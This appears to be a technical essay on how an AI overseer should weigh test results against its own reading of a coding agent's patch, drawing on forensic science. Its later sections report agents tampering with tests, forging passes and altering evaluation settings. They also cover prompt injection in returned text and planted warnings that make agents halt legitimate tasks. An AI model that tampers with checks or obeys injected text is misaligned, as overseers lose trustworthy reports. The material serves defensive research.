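Agreement is also a poor way to measure accuracy when no labelled cases are available. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement typically assume independent errors and fail when models share them. Checking for contradictions avoids part of the problem, because a model that affirms both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, even if the correct answer is unknown. But these checks find nothing when several models consistently make the same mistake, so some labelled cases are unavoidable.

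A test suite runs the code, so it may share fewer errors with an overseer than a second model would. The advantage is smaller if the overseer wrote the tests itself, because a misreading of the bug report would affect both the tests and the overseer's own judgment.

### Accept, reject or escalate

The probability becomes a decision once the developer has put a cost on each mistake. Suppose accepting a bad patch costs 10, rejecting a good one costs 2, and escalation costs 1, whether to a human or to a more thorough check. If p is the chance that the patch works, the expected costs are

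accept: 10(1 − p)
reject: 2p
escalate: 1.

Accepting is cheapest when p is above 90%, rejecting when it is below 50%, and escalating in between. (The threshold of 10 to 1 used earlier applied to an overseer that could only merge or hold back, with different costs.)

The overseer should escalate the export patch whether its chance of working is 58% or 70%. Dependence changes the decision when the signals agree. If they are independent, the patch has a 93% chance of working and the overseer would accept it. Dependence lowers that chance to 86%, so the overseer should escalate, because accepting has an expected loss of 1.36, compared with 1 for escalating. The decision switches from accepting to escalating once the overseer catches fewer than about 58% of the bad patches that pass the tests. In the dependent version, 528 of every 1,000 patches get two favourable findings, and 72 of these are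 bad. Accepting all 528 would bring a total loss of 720, compared with 528 for escalating them all.

This result is awkward for the developer because no combination of these two signals now reaches 90%. The overseer would accept no patches on its own and would escalate 690 of every 1,000. Lowering the threshold would only hide the problem. It would be better to add a third signal that errs on different patches, or to find an easier way to check doubtful ones. For the export patch, running the export on one suitable name would take much less effort than a human review.

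Escalation is worth considering only if it costs less than ab/(a + b), where a and b are the costs of the two mistakes. Here the limit is 1.67. The calculation assumes that the more thorough check is always right. If the check let through one bad patch in ten, escalating would cost 1 + (1 − p), and the thresholds would move to 89% and 67%, making outright rejection more attractive.

### Six ways to divide the work

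A developer also has to decide whether the tool or the overseer comes first and who settles their conflicts. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) describes six levels of algorithm use for forensic examiners, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The last column below is an inference about which overseers each level might suit.

| Level | When the algorithm runs | Basis of the conclusion | Who settles conflicts | Possible use by an overseer |
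|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Never | Expert's opinion | No conflict arises | Work for which no tool exists |
| 1. Assistance | After the opinion, if the expert wishes | Expert's opinion | The expert | A short trial of a new tool |
| 2. Quality control | Always after the opinion | Expert's opinion, supported by the algorithm | Written procedure | Code review, as in the patch case |
| 3. Informed evaluation | Always before the opinion | Algorithm's output, supported by the expert | Written procedure | Logs too long to read without a search tool |
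| 4. Dominated evaluation | The algorithm evaluates and the expert checks that it applies | Algorithm's output | Written procedure | Training rewards from a well-tested scorer |
| 5. Algorithm only | No expert takes part | Algorithm's output | No conflict arises | Checking that a program compiles |

Level 2 fits the patch case because it preserves the blind first reading and makes the tests compulsory. Swofford and Champod point out that at Level 1, nothing prevents an expert from wrongly discounting an algorithm's result when it conflicts with her own. Another weakness of optional checks is that AI agents have seldom run them. Level 3 replaces the independent reading with a better-informed one. That may be worthwhile for a long log, but the developer must then measure the tool and the overseer as a single signal.

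For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod recommend Level 2 or 3 after a brief pilot at Level 1. They advise moving gradually because examiners need time to trust an algorithm and learn how to defend it in court. An AI overseer doesn't need this time, so the developer can choose a level from measured error rates alone.

Levels 2 to 4 require a written procedure for conflicts. Swofford and Champod recommend a protocol by Montani and colleagues as a reasonable framework but do not describe its steps. In the patch case, the cost thresholds can serve as the procedure. An overseer that screens commands and cannot wait for a human reply would also need a default, such as denying the command whenever the calculation results in escalation.

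### Formula or discretion

With these thresholds, the overseer doesn't choose how to combine its reading with the tests. Research on human experts gives strong reasons to prefer a fixed formula, though it may seem wasteful when the overseer is a capable model that can explain its objection. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies in 1954 and found that statistical predictions consistently beat those of skilled people. According to Swofford and Champod, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the task or the judges' experience. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even formulas with crude weights do well, so the advantage doesn't depend on sophisticated statistics.

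These studies compare ways of combining information, which can include an expert's opinion. The patch calculation is mechanical in this sense even though the overseer's reading is one of its inputs. Morrison objects to the reverse arrangement, in which an examiner blends a statistical model's output with her own impressions. He calls this "pernicious" because the technology can give a false impression of scientific validity. Feeding the reading into a formula with measured rates avoids that problem, although Morrison would prefer to replace subjective judgement altogether.

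Experts who are allowed to adjust a formula's answer often make it worse. Swofford and Champod describe experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people's changes often made an algorithm's forecasts less accurate. The researchers still thought adjustments might be worth allowing, because people who could make them were more willing to use the algorithm. A developer doesn't have to persuade an AI overseer to use a tool by letting it make adjustments, so this argument for discretion mostly doesn't apply to AI.

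None of these studies tested an AI overseer, and a model might combine evidence better than a clinician does. But experiments on tool conflicts show little sign of this so far, since models adopted false results they could have corrected and ignored correct ones.

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for discretion. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should set the formula aside, because a broken leg will keep him home but is too rare for the formula to include.

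A tool can also produce a precise answer in conditions where nobody has tested it. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), the prosecution relied on STRmix, a program that calculates likelihood ratios from mixtures of several people's DNA. Criminal Legal News reports that nobody had validated STRmix for six or more contributors, and that a defence expert showed good reason to believe the sample had at least that many. The court excluded the result, which it would have kept if it had followed a rule of always trusting the program.

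Swofford and Champod report a concern in medicine that doctors are too quick to find exceptions to the statistics and return to their own judgement. An AI overseer could do the same with a tool's output, since it can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict.

### A rule for overrides

To override a test result, an overseer needs information that the measured rates do not reflect. General doubt about the patch is not enough, because the ratio for "wrong" already includes it, and using it again to dismiss the test result would count it twice. This requirement suggests four conditions for an override. They are inferred from the forensic and psychological evidence and have not been tested on AI overseers.

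1. The overseer must show that the case lies outside the conditions in which the developer measured the tool, or name a specific fact that the tool could not register. Someone else must be able to check the reason.
2. It should record the reason before it sees the tool result. Morrison notes that users of statistical systems must judge whether their test data suit the case, but can do so before they analyse the evidence. They then cannot know which side their choice will favour.
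3. If a cheap check could settle the point, the overseer must run it instead of overriding.
4. An override may only lead to escalation, unless overrides of the same kind have a good enough record to justify more.

The objection to the export patch meets the first two conditions because the overseer recorded both the flaw and the gap in the tests before it saw the results. With the ordinary test suite, no override is necessary because the calculation already leads to escalation. A pass from the stricter suite has a ratio of about 16, so even if the overseer had hesitantly judged the patch wrong, the chance that it works would be 93%, and the overseer would accept it. But the stricter suite may not test quotation marks either, so an override would be useful if the overseer could not simply test a name containing them.

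The fourth condition follows from the costs. Escalating a patch that the formula would accept costs 1 and saves 10 if the patch is bad, so it is worthwhile when more than 10% of such patches are bad. Escalating a patch that the formula would reject is worthwhile when more than half of such patches are good, but accepting one requires more than 90% to be good. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need 29 such patches in a row to turn out good, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

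To judge the overseer's overrides, the developer records what the formula would have decided, what the overseer did, the reason it gave and whether the patch turned out to be bad. Suppose accepting a bad patch does 10 times as much harm as escalating a patch, and the overseer escalates 40 patches that the formula would have accepted. If 9 are bad, the escalations cause 40 units of harm and prevent 90. If only 3 are bad, they prevent just 30, and the overseer should lose permission to escalate patches that the formula would accept. The developer also needs to check a random sample of patches that the overseer did not override, because the record would otherwise omit the cases where it should have.

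A reason for making exceptions to the formula belongs in the formula if it keeps recurring. In the dependent version of the patch case, the overseer objects to 162 passing patches. Suppose 60 of these objections name a concrete input that no test covers, and 27 of those 60 patches are bad, compared with 21 of the other 102. The first kind of objection has a ratio of 0.26, and the second has a weaker ratio of 0.81. The export patch, which drew an objection of the first kind, would have a 55% chance of working, and the overseer would still escalate it.

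### Two DNA programs and one sample

Tools can also conflict with each other. In a federal drug possession case in California, two programs analysed a faint mixture of DNA from a plastic bag that held the drugs. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed to the mixture, while its competitor TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

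Both results favour the defendant, but the difference between them could decide a case. If the other evidence put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that his DNA was in the mixture, a ratio of 24 would reduce those odds to about 42 to 1, while a ratio of 1.2 million would reverse them to 1,200 to 1 against. Multiplying the two ratios would be worse than choosing either, because both programs analysed the same sample.

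Much of the gap came from the programs' settings. A DNA profile is a series of peaks, and laboratories ignore peaks below a chosen height because they may be noise. STRmix ran with a threshold of 40 units, while TrueAllele used much lower peaks. In a reply to Thompson, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) counted 24 peaks in the data for STRmix and 210 in the data for TrueAllele, which Perlin's company makes. When they lowered the STRmix threshold to 10, STRmix's ratio rose to 4.8 million. Across the thresholds they tried, it ranged from 3.35 to 30.5 million. Thompson also attributed part of the gap to differences between the programs' models and to an ad hoc procedure in TrueAllele, a description that Perlin and colleagues dispute.

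Kalafut, Curran and colleagues replied from the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). They obtained a ratio of about 125,000 with a threshold of 25, but said they did not know whether this was a better answer, because a lower threshold may let in noise as well as real signal. When they lowered the threshold to 10 and assumed three contributors instead of two, the ratio fell to 4.

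Thompson recommends repeating the analysis with different thresholds and reporting any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues object that this would leave the analyst with several likelihood ratios (LRs) and no way to tell which is best, and that the analyst might be tempted to go "LR shopping" for a convenient one. Borrowing a comparison from the forensic statistician Charles Berger, they say that a disagreement between two weather forecasters shows only that forecasts can differ, but that we would know whom to believe if one had been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%. Laboratories can build such a record only with samples whose contributors they know, and Thompson also calls for tests of this kind.

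Repeating an analysis can show that a result is fragile, but not which version is correct. When two tools give conflicting results, the overseer should first compare their inputs and settings, then their records on similar cases. If the decision still depends on which tool it believes, it should escalate. The developer should fix the settings in advance and have the system log every run.

Rerunning a tool until it gives the desired result can make that result weaker evidence. Suppose a test suite is erratic, and a bad patch has an independent 30% chance of passing on each run. An overseer that runs the suite up to three times and stops at the first pass would accept 66% of bad patches, and the ratio for a pass would fall from 3.17 to about 1.5.

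### Agents that escalate

Investigators who check whether images, videos and recordings are genuine routinely get conflicting results from their detectors, because each detector looks for different traces. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI agent to manage the detectors. The agent would choose which ones to run and in what order, convert their scores into calibrated probabilities, and combine them, accounting for each detector's reliability and for correlations between detectors. If the evidence were weak or contradictory, the agent would decline to decide. It would also record every tool, version and setting so that others could repeat the analysis.

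Boato and colleagues prefer this to majority voting, which hides the evidence behind the final score. They also mention conformal prediction, a family of methods that can limit the error rate among the cases a system does decide. These limits normally hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful when new image generators appear almost continuously. The article is a position paper and has no experiment showing that such an agent makes fewer mistakes.

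An overseer should not decide whether to escalate solely by whether its signals disagree. In the patch case, if the test fails but the overseer reads the patch as "right", the patch has at most a 33% chance of working, so the overseer should reject it. If the test passes and the overseer reads the patch as "right", it should still escalate when the two signals are dependent. The agent that Boato and colleagues propose could get both cases right if it actually accounted for correlations, but they list several possible methods without choosing one. They also suggest having several agents answer independently and then debate. A developer who adopts this should count only the answers given before the debate as separate signals.

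*AgentFoX* (2026) describes an agent that partly applies this idea to detecting AI-generated images. It first uses a model that can interpret images to look for visible oddities, such as impossible geometry. It then gathers results from detectors of low-level traces, with their raw scores converted into probabilities by functions fitted on training data. A separate step resolves inconsistencies before the agent writes its report. This order resembles a blind first reading followed by tools, but a language model guides the combination, so the system probably retains some of the discretion that Meehl's successors warned about.

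Whoever receives an escalated case needs better evidence than the overseer had. One fingerprint laboratory let disputes between examiners rise through several levels of management, and two reached the laboratory director. According to a presentation on NIST's website, the policy failed because it set two opinions against each other when nobody knew the true answer and research didn't support one over the other. Many of the disputes concerned borderline prints. An overseer that passes a doubtful patch to a larger model without new evidence risks ending up with two opinions and no way to decide between them.

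Fingerprint examiners also separate advice from verification. Under NIST's *Standard for Consultation During Friction Ridge Examination*, a consultant who has seen both prints may not later verify the examiner's conclusion. Similarly, a model that has helped an overseer resolve a conflict should not also supply the independent second reading.

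## Checking that a tool result is authentic

The calculations so far have assumed that "all tests passed" is a true report of tests that ran on the export patch. The overseer can't confirm this from the report alone. The same line could appear if the test program wrongly counted a crash as a pass, or if the coding agent altered the test suite. Before the overseer gives the result any weight, it needs to know how the result was produced and who could have changed it.

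### Four ways a result can mislead

| Problem | Example in the patch case | What the overseer sees | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tool error | The test program crashes and counts the crash as a pass | An ordinary pass, perhaps with an odd run time or a different result on a second run | Running the tool on cases with known answers |
| False data | A project note wrongly states that other code already handles quotation marks | A plausible fact in a genuine document | Comparing the note with the code, or with a source its writer doesn't control |
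| Planted instructions | A comment or log entry addresses the reviewer and asks for approval | Commands in a place that should hold only data | Treating returned text as data |
| Changed tool or test environment | The agent has altered the tests, their settings or the program that reports the results | An ordinary pass | Rerunning the tests in a clean copy |

Some misleading results involve no bad intent. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic graders on 1,374 sets of files that coding agents left behind. The graders disagreed on 18. In five of these, one grader counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent changed the tests to fit its code or added tests that did not compile. In the last, parts of the program did not always run in the same order, so identical files could pass one run and fail the next.

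Programmers routinely update tests when they fix a bug, so a changed test isn't proof that the agent cheated. The overseer should run the original tests and review the agent's versions as part of the patch.

### What tampering does to the likelihood ratio

Let t be the probability that a bad patch comes with a tampered test run, one that reports a pass whatever the patch does. The other bad patches get an honest run and pass at the ordinary false pass rate f. Then

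P(pass | the patch does not work) = t + (1 − t) × f

LR(pass) = (1 − false alarm rate) / [t + (1 − t) × f].

The denominator of this fraction is at least t, so a pass is worth at most 1/t. Accidental reporting errors limit its value in a similar way. Suppose a tool passes 99% of good patches and 0.1% of bad ones. A pass is worth 990 without tampering, but only about 19 if t is 5%.

The ordinary test suite in the patch case has a false pass rate of 30%, so tampering makes less difference to it. The table covers the case where the tests pass, the overseer judges the patch "right", and the errors of the tests and the overseer are independent.

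| t | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that the patch works | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 93% | Accept |
| 5% | 2.84 | 92% | Accept |
| 20% | 2.16 | 89.6% | Escalate |
| 50% | 1.46 | 85% | Escalate |

The overseer accepts only if the probability is at least 90%, so its decision changes when t reaches about 17.5%. A failing result remains strong evidence because an agent has little reason to fake one. A t of 20% raises that result's likelihood ratio only from 0.07 to 0.09.

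Detected tampering is evidence against the patch. Suppose t is 20%, and a check exposes three quarters of the tampered runs without ever flagging an honest one. Then 29% of bad patches pass unflagged (5% with undetected tampering and 24% through weak tests). An unflagged pass multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 3.28, slightly more than if nobody had tampered, because the check exposes 15% of the bad patches.

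Estimating t is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with opportunities to cheat and found cheating in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Tampering was one of six kinds of cheating counted. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Hard tasks also produce more bad patches, so an average over all tasks probably understates t.

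Recorded cheating doesn't give the rate directly either. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found cheating in 69% of 456 agent runs, but they had selected these from more than 31,000, and some came from attempts to provoke cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants hidden solutions and tests as bait and detects when an agent opens them. Every detection is a real case of cheating, but agents may also cheat in ways the bait doesn't reveal. A developer who used bait to measure tampering would therefore get a lower bound on t, and the resulting cap of 1/t would be too high.

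### Clean copies and separate judging

The simplest defence is to discard the environment the agent worked in and test its patch in a fresh one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup in which developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment. A model judge then examined the patches that passed, and successful cheating earned no reward.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much such measures help by working out which ways of cheating each measure would have blocked on its own. They used 419 recorded episodes of cheating across 178 task set-ups. The percentages are shares of the set-ups with the relevant weakness.

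| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Run the checker in a separate environment | Closes 82% to 95% on four of seven kinds of weakness |
| Hide the checker's files until it runs | Closes most leaks of protected information |
| Make task files read-only | Closes about a third of the routes for altering trusted files and settings |
| Run the agent as an ordinary user, without special rights | Closes about half of the leaks and half of the routes for altering trusted files and settings |
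| Restrict low-level system functions | Closes 2% |
| Block network access | Closes 2% |

These are estimates from past runs, and an agent blocked from one approach might have tried another. None of the measures helped when a checker treated a failure as a success or used criteria that were too weak. A clean environment also fails if the files the agent submits contain the problem. In one theorem-proving task, the submitted files included a setting that switched off part of the proof checker, so a false proof passed even after a complete rebuild.

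Houlamy and colleagues go further with SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging the results.

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies out only the changed files in the directories meant for its work.
2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original project.
3. A small program runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. It doesn't know which outputs are correct.
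4. A trusted program outside that environment compares the outputs with the expected answers.

For the export patch, the fresh environment would receive a customer's name and return the exported row. The trusted program would then check whether the name stayed in its column. A forged "all tests passed" message would have no effect, because the trusted program doesn't read such messages.

SplitBench accepted none of 429 tampering attempts, but this result was guaranteed. AI agents wrote the attempts while converting the tasks to SplitBench, and a converted task could enter the study only if it rejected all of its attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of the same attempts, which does show how easy those graders were to fool.

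A later experiment is better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass all 180 converted tasks without solving them. It had access to the checking code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests and 5 used answers that were already public. In 3, the model's code took over the program running the tests and supplied acceptable outputs by other means. In the remaining one, the model read an answer that someone had left in the checking code by mistake.

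The 33 passes through weak tests belong in the false pass rate f, since isolation can't make a test stricter. If only the last four count as tampering, t is about 2.4% and a pass could be worth up to 42, even if the model always tries to cheat. But four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers had told the model not to try to escape its container.

Separate judging is fairly cheap. Converting a task cost a median of about $10 in model fees, and agents worked for about as long as before. But 22 of the 202 tasks could not be converted, mostly because they required something like a running service or set a speed target. Many of the converted tasks still rely on the test program's own report to check that old features work. An agent could forge those results, but not the results for the feature it was asked to build.

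### Keeping the agent away from the tools

A developer can also prevent the agent from changing the checker. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, had two small models edit machine-learning code to improve a test score. Each model changed the code that calculated or reported the score in exactly half of its runs, perhaps because one of the two agent set-ups always edited this code and the other never did. The rate is therefore weak evidence about stronger agents. Calculating the score with a protected copy of the code stopped these changes from having any effect, but raised the median run time by 25% to 31%.

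Protecting the scoring code did not stop the training program from cheating by reading the test data. Scripted attacks that tried both tampering with the scoring code and reading the test data succeeded every time until the researchers blocked both.

Thaman found that similar restrictions reduced cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% without lowering task success. One restriction removed the grader's files from the agent's workspace. If restrictions reduced tampering by the same proportion in the patch case, t would fall from 20% to about 2.5%, and the overseer could again accept a patch with two favourable findings.

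The agent can affect a check through more than the test files. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stops any processes the agent left running and ignores instruction files it left behind. It reads the grade from the grader's output rather than from a saved file, which the agent could have edited. It also checks that the grader program still matches its released version. Each protection takes work to maintain, and a developer can easily miss one.

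### Known answers and a different route

A known-answer check runs the tool on a case whose correct result the overseer already knows. For the export patch, the overseer could run the tests on the original code, which should fail on "Smith, Jr." If every test passes, either the tests cannot detect the bug or something is wrong with the run. Houlamy and colleagues applied this check to every converted task, which had to fail an unchanged project and pass the official solution.

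Testing the original code can't reveal tampering introduced by the patch. The overseer could add a test that is certain to fail and run it with the patch, so that a report that everything passed would be false. This would take only one more run, but an agent that knew about the trick could forge a report that includes the expected failure, so the developer should choose the test after the agent has finished and change it each time.

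A second tool is most useful if it uses a different method to reach the answer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an ordinary evaluator that ran agents' code inside a testing framework. The framework also loaded files the agents had supplied, which let the agents fake a pass in several ways. A stricter evaluator ran each solution without the framework and compared its output with the correct answer. This blocked the three known ways of cheating, but there may be others.

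In the patch case, the overseer could export a few names and open the file with a standard spreadsheet reader. The agent may have altered the project's tests, but it has no access to that reader. However, someone has to find or build a second tool for each kind of work.

Disagreement between the two tools doesn't alone prove tampering. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control in which the agent changed nothing, and the reported score still differed from the trusted one in 11 of 240 runs. They label such cases inconclusive unless there is direct evidence of tampering, such as a change to the scoring code. An overseer should do the same and look for the cause before it accuses the agent.

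### Chain of custody

Forensic laboratories protect physical evidence with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. A court can use this record to confirm that the laboratory tested the same item the police collected.

Software can keep a similar record with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Altering the file changes its hash. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the system running an agent, not the model itself, should carry out each tool call and sign a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) likewise provides no way to sign a model's own prose or text from an untrusted source, so neither can pass as a verified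 result.

For the export patch, the record would include hashes of the patch, the original tests and the clean environment, followed by the command and its output. The overseer could then confirm that the passing result came from this version of the patch and not an earlier one.

A script's actions are harder to trace than a direct file edit. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that logs every action its agent takes, can record directly which file an editing tool changed, but it has to compare the folder before and after a script runs to find out what the script did. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that only two of four vendors offered cryptographic signing for tool calls or the reasoning behind them.

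A signed log, like a custody record, can't show what happened before the record began. A custody record can show that a glass fragment came from the suspect's coat, but not that nobody planted it there before the police arrived. Similarly, if an agent alters the tests before they run, the log will contain a valid signature on a misleading pass. The tests therefore also need to run in a clean environment that the agent hasn't altered.

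Custody is also harder to protect when a coding agent works on the same machines as the checker. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents under evaluation changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they also tried to trick the scorer by tampering with logs. Software does have one advantage over physical evidence, because the overseer can test identical copies of a patch as often as it likes, whereas a blood sample can run out.

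Records that an agent cannot edit can make tampering much easier to identify. Zheng and colleagues used such records to determine whether agents had cheated in 144 runs. Their system reached a verdict in 126 runs and was right in 96% of those. A model given only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. That is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the records. The system also wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest runs where cheating had been possible. Checking the records took less than two minutes and needed no model, but the full analysis cost $5 to $10 per run.

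### Treating returned text as data

An authentic result can still contain text that someone wrote to influence the overseer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of model judges and treats attacks on the judge as a separate category. The most detailed measurements, however, come from agents doing ordinary computer work.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in files, program output and other material that 19 models encountered while working on tasks. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. The models openly refused in at most 1% of runs, so an overseer might see something suspicious and not report it. The researchers then tested defences on five models, using a set of tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

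| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the model not to follow instructions in returned text | 14.3% |
| Marking where returned text begins and ends, and what kind it is | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 41.9% |
| Separate safety classifiers | 43.8% and 44.0% |

A plain instruction worked best, but about one attack in seven still succeeded. The instruction also lowered Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate by 16.9 points and raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's by 42.4, so a developer would have to measure the effect on its own overseer.

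A more thorough approach is to keep raw tool output away from the model that decides whether to allow an action. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to approve each action an agent proposed. That model saw only the user's request and a short structured history. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, while the agent completed only slightly fewer ordinary tasks. Each task took about 1.4 times as long, or up to 2.3 times during an attack. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, and mostly known attacks written by hand.

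When the checker blocked a suspicious action outright, the agent completed 0% to 13% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67% to 86% when the checker explained the problem and allowed one more try.

A code reviewer has to read the code, so complete separation is impossible. But the overseer doesn't need the full text of a test log to learn the result. A program could extract the number of tests that ran, passed and failed, and discard everything else. Similarly, the trusted program in SplitBench accepts only values in a fixed format and below a set size. The overseer would lose details that sometimes explain a failure. If it needs them, a separate copy of the overseer could read the full log and report back in the same fixed format.

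### Planted doubts

An attacker can also exploit an overseer that is too suspicious. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added false warnings to untrusted text in 51 otherwise legitimate tasks and counted how often an agent completed the original task but failed the version with the warning. Xiao then told the agents to put caution first and repeated the test.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first |
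|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks without warnings under both sets of instructions, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem. The cautious agents were also not necessarily better at recognising real risks. In a small test with seven tasks, DeepSeek always stopped when a document carried an explicit warning, but it never stopped when the document described the same legal restriction in neutral language. The difference was smaller for the other two models, and the pattern was not consistent in a second set of tasks.

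Xiao's remedy was to have the agent check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping, and to give it labels showing how far to trust each source. On 15 document tasks, this raised completion from 13–33% under the cautious instructions to 73–100%. GPT-5.4 improved much less on publishing tasks, from 31% to 38%. The labels were accurate because the experimenter supplied them, whereas a real system would have to establish where each text came from. The remedy also depends on keeping the official records safe from tampering, since agents nearly always stopped on the document tasks when Xiao altered those records.

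The same attack could work on an overseer. Suppose the export patch passes its tests and the overseer reads the patch as "right", but someone has left a comment claiming that the test suite is compromised. If the overseer discards the test result because of the comment, its estimate of the chance that the patch works falls from 93% to 80%, and it escalates the patch to a human. Similar comments on every patch would cause it to escalate 492 of every 1,000 unnecessarily. At the costs used earlier, escalating those 492 patches would cost 492, while accepting them all, including the bad ones, would cost 360.

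Anyone can write such a comment, so it is about as likely to appear when the tests are sound as when they are not (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and it should not reduce the weight of the pass. The comment may still be true, and checking it by rerunning the original tests in a clean copy takes little effort. If the patch passes again, the overseer can keep its verdict. If it fails, the overseer should use the clean result and investigate why the first run differed.

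## Reporting the finding and its uncertainty

The maintainer who receives the overseer's verdict on the export patch will act on it without repeating the review. If the overseer writes only "possible bug, please check", she can't tell how strong the evidence is, what the tests showed or which parts of the program nobody examined. Forensic standards describe what a reader in her position needs to know. A good template based on them helps AI overseers but isn't enough, because models often detect a conflict and then leave it out of their final answer.

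### What the report should contain

The reporting part of ISO 21043 covers more than the text of a report. According to ISO, it also sets requirements for reviewing reports and case records, for issuing reports and for testimony. More detailed advice comes from ENFSI (2024), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, whose guideline on evaluative reporting dates from 2015. An evaluative report assesses how strongly the findings support one account of events over another. It should include:

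- the propositions, and the background information behind the evaluation
- the items the laboratory received, and the items it examined
- the significant findings and their evaluation
- the conclusion
- a warning that new background information may change the conclusion.

An overseer's report needs all of this. The maintainer can compare what the overseer received with what it examined to see what nobody has checked. The overseer should also report any conflict between its own reading and a tool result, how it settled the conflict, and the error rates behind its conclusion. ENFSI's list has no separate entry for any of these three, although it isn't meant to be exhaustive.

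ENFSI also sets four general requirements. Balance means evaluating the findings against at least two competing propositions. An examiner with no alternative to compare must say that she is not reporting on the value of the findings. Logic means reporting how probable the findings are if a proposition is true, not how probable the proposition is. Robustness means the conclusion can withstand cross-examination, and transparency means a reader can trace how the examiner reached it.

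A report can be factually correct and still mislead. In one of ENFSI's examples, an examiner finds two rare fibres on a victim that she can't distinguish from those of the suspect's jacket. This sounds incriminating, but finding only two may be evidence against the alleged contact if it would have left many. Similarly, "all 12 tests that ran passed" would mislead the maintainer if the other 188 tests in the suite never started.

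An examiner can also mislead a court by evaluating a proposition that isn't in dispute. Suppose police find a victim's DNA on a suspect's hands, and he says it got there through ordinary social contact. An examiner who lacks data on how DNA transfers might prefer to report only that the DNA is the victim's. ENFSI rejects this because nobody disputes whose DNA it is, and a court could mistake the huge likelihood ratio for the DNA's source for strong evidence of an assault. An AI overseer would make the examiner's mistake if it replaced "the patch works" with "the patch passes its tests" because that is easier to establish.

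The case file holds much more than the report, including the methods, every discussion with the client, and the probabilities the examiner assigned to possible results before the examination. The overseer's equivalent is a log of its blind reading, each item released to it, and each tool run. Its stated confidence of 80% also belongs in the log rather than in the report, where the maintainer might take it literally.

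### Error rates and the conditions behind them

ENFSI lets examiners rely on experience when data are scarce, provided that they can explain the grounds for their opinion. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was stricter in a 2016 report, quoted in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (Swofford and Champod, 2022). It called claims of more certainty than empirical evidence can demonstrate "scientifically invalid" and said that neither personal experience nor professional practice could replace a demonstration of accuracy. The stricter rule suits an AI overseer better. A lawyer can question a human examiner about her training and past cases, but a model's account of its own experience may be invented, and it is easy to test the model on labelled cases instead.

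The overseer should disclose the error rates for the combination of findings it actually has. Suppose the developer tried the test suite and the overseer on 500 good and 500 bad patches by this agent. The tests passed 475 of the good patches and 150 of the bad ones. The overseer's blind reading was "wrong" for 95 of those 475 and for 60 of those 150. The pair of findings in the patch case therefore has a likelihood ratio of

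(95/500) / (60/500) = 1.58,

which slightly favours "works". Multiplying the separate ratios would give 0.90 and slightly favour "does not work", because it ignores the dependence between the two signals.

The number of cases shows how precise the ratio is. With these counts, a 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. With prior odds of 1.5, the patch has a 64% to 76% chance of working, and the overseer should escalate anywhere in that range. The decision is more sensitive to the prior odds. If only 30% of the agent's patches for this kind of task were good, the chance would be about 40%, and the overseer should reject the patch under the costs used earlier. ENFSI recommends trying different probabilities in this way when the examiner is unsure of them.

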